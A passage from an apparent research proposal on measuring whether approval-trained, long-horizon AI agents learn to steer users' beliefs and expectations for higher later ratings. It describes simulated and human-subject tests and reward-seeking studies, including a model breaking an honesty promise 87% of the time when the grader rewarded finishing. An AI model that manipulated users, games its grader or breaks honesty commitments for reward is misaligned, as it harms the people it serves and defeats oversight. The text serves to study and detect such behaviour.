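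Even with equal data, the long-horizon agents may learn more slowly, because a sum of six scores is noisier than a single score. Researchers could rescale the credits to the same spread and compare agents both at the end of training and when they have moved equally far from the starting model. They should also confirm that each agent has improved on its own objective, to avoid another inconclusive result like that of the ten-step runs by Williams and colleagues.

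The researchers would then randomly assign people to the agents. Before the conversation, participants would write down what they wanted the document to say. They would also rate statements about the topic, their own judgement, the quality they expected and their trust in AI. They would answer the same questions after the conversation and again a week later. The agents would never see any of these answers.

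Asking about so many things lets researchers find steering that nobody predicted. They could train a classifier on half of the participants to guess which agent a person had talked with from that person's answers before and after the conversation. If the classifier beat chance on the other half, the agents must have affected people differently, whatever the direction. This also takes a large sample. If the only effect were a 2-point difference on one question, the best possible classifier would guess correctly about 52% of the time.

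The main result would be the difference between the long-horizon and short-horizon agents trained on approval. About 2,000 people for each kind of agent would be enough to detect a 2-point difference. Testing whether the horizon matters more when the reward is approval than when it is task success would take more people, because it compares two differences, each with its own sampling error. Detecting a 2-point gap between those differences would take about 3,900 people for each of the four kinds of agent, or nearly 16,000 in total, and their pay would come to about $63,000.

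### Replacing the changed user with the original one

Suppose the long-horizon agent trained on approval does change people more and also earns more reward. The extra reward may still come from better work. Researchers can test this in simulation by putting the original user back and seeing whether the extra reward disappears. They need a simulator that stores the user's beliefs, trust and expectations separately from the conversation, as the Bayesian network does for beliefs. The test has three steps:

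1. Run a conversation for three turns and save it.
2. Make a second copy of the user with the original beliefs, trust and expectations, and leave the transcript unchanged.
3. Have both copies rate the same later replies.

If $\theta_0$ is the user's original state and $\theta_t$ the state after turn $t$, the reward that comes from having changed the user is

$$G=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s>t}\big(r_{\theta_t}(h_s,y_s)-r_{\theta_0}(h_s,y_s)\big)\Big].$$

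In the earlier example of the slow program, the agent earned 4 points and then 9 whether it asked which part was slow or discouraged the user. If the original user were restored, the question would still lead to a 9, because the user's answer is in the transcript and the fix works just as well. The discouraging remark would lose its benefit. A user with normal expectations might give the ordinary fix 6 points instead of 9, so $G$ would be 3.

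A positive $G$ shows that changing the user increases the agent's reward, but the agent might have changed the user even without that reward. To test whether the reward reinforced the influence, researchers could train another long-horizon agent on approval and take all its later ratings from the restored user. This resembles the path-specific training of Farquhar, Carey and Everitt. If the new agent steered people less than the original one, the reward from changed users would be the cause of the original agent's extra steering.

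$G$ doesn't distinguish good influence from bad, since it would also be positive if the agent had taught the user something true that made later replies more useful. Researchers would have to judge the benefit separately, by comparing the finished document with the participant's original notes and asking the participant a week later whether they were happy with the result.

An experimenter can't reset a real person but can have every participant rate the same reply. All participants would work on the same task and, after the third turn, rate a prepared answer to a related question. If those who had talked with the long-horizon agent rated that answer higher on average, the agent must have changed how they rate, because random assignment makes the groups otherwise comparable.

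### Changing what the agent believes

All these tests change or measure the user. Another approach is to change what the agent believes will earn reward and see whether its behaviour changes too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to test whether models follow the grader, the automated process that scores them in training, when users or developers want something different.

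They made two copies of a model and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks. In the documents for one copy, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. The documents for the other copy reverse the two preferences. If $R_1$ is the share of answers in a given style when the grader prefers it, and $R_2$ the share when users prefer it, the measure is

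$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive value means the model tends to side with the grader. To test the method, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during training, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to break a promise of honesty to finish its work. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The gap between the two conditions grew from 0.7 to 4.2 on the log-odds scale.

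Højmark and colleagues suggest that the method could measure other tendencies too. To adapt it to steering, researchers could make two copies of each agent from the proposed experiment, with a different set of documents for each copy. One set would describe users who rate later replies higher when the agent makes the early decisions for them, and the other would describe users who rate later replies higher when they make those decisions themselves. In both sets, the opening reply would get the same rating either way. If only the long-horizon agent's openings followed the documents, that would be good evidence that it chose those openings for their later reward.

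The agent might also follow the documents because it assumed that high ratings meant users were satisfied and well served. Højmark and colleagues had a similar problem in early trials that described only one party's preferences. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style and reasoned that the leadership must want it too. The adapted documents would therefore need to say that users are better off with whichever opening leads to lower ratings.

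This approach puts no participants at risk and avoids stating the preference in the prompt, where a capable model might recognize a test. But it can detect only steering that depends on the agent's beliefs about reward. Training can also reinforce flattery as a habit, which new documents might not affect, so a negative result would be weak evidence against steering in general. Researchers would also need to guess the direction of steering when writing the documents. So far the method has been applied to coding and related tasks, and models didn't always recall the implanted beliefs during those tasks.

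### Ethics

Shen and colleagues hid their agents' aims from participants with the approval of an ethics board, avoided extreme topics and explained everything at the end. The proposed experiment is harder to approve in one respect, because nobody would know in advance what the agents had learned, whereas Shen and colleagues chose their agents' aims. Researchers should therefore run the simulations first, read samples of the conversations, and let people talk only with agents whose behaviour looks tolerable on low-stakes tasks. This precaution makes the test less like training and may remove some of the steering the test is meant to find.

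Warning people during the conversation would protect them but also weaken the effect the experiment is meant to measure. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from an agent with a harmful hidden aim. For some of them, the interface flagged manipulative tactics and explained what the agent might be trying to achieve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the agent's aim than the beliefs of people who saw no warnings. If warnings had the same effect in the proposed experiment, a 15-point shift would shrink to about 3 points, and detecting it would take about 20 times as many people. The warnings would be more useful after the conversation, when researchers could show participants where the agent had tried to influence them.

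Recruiting lonely or dependent people would greatly reduce the sample needed to detect targeted steering, but it would expose them to an agent that may have learned to exploit people like them. Researchers could instead simulate these users, and test volunteers using a harmless substitute for the vulnerability. For example, they could train an agent to exploit people who are unsure which of two similar notebooks to buy, and test whether it identifies those people.
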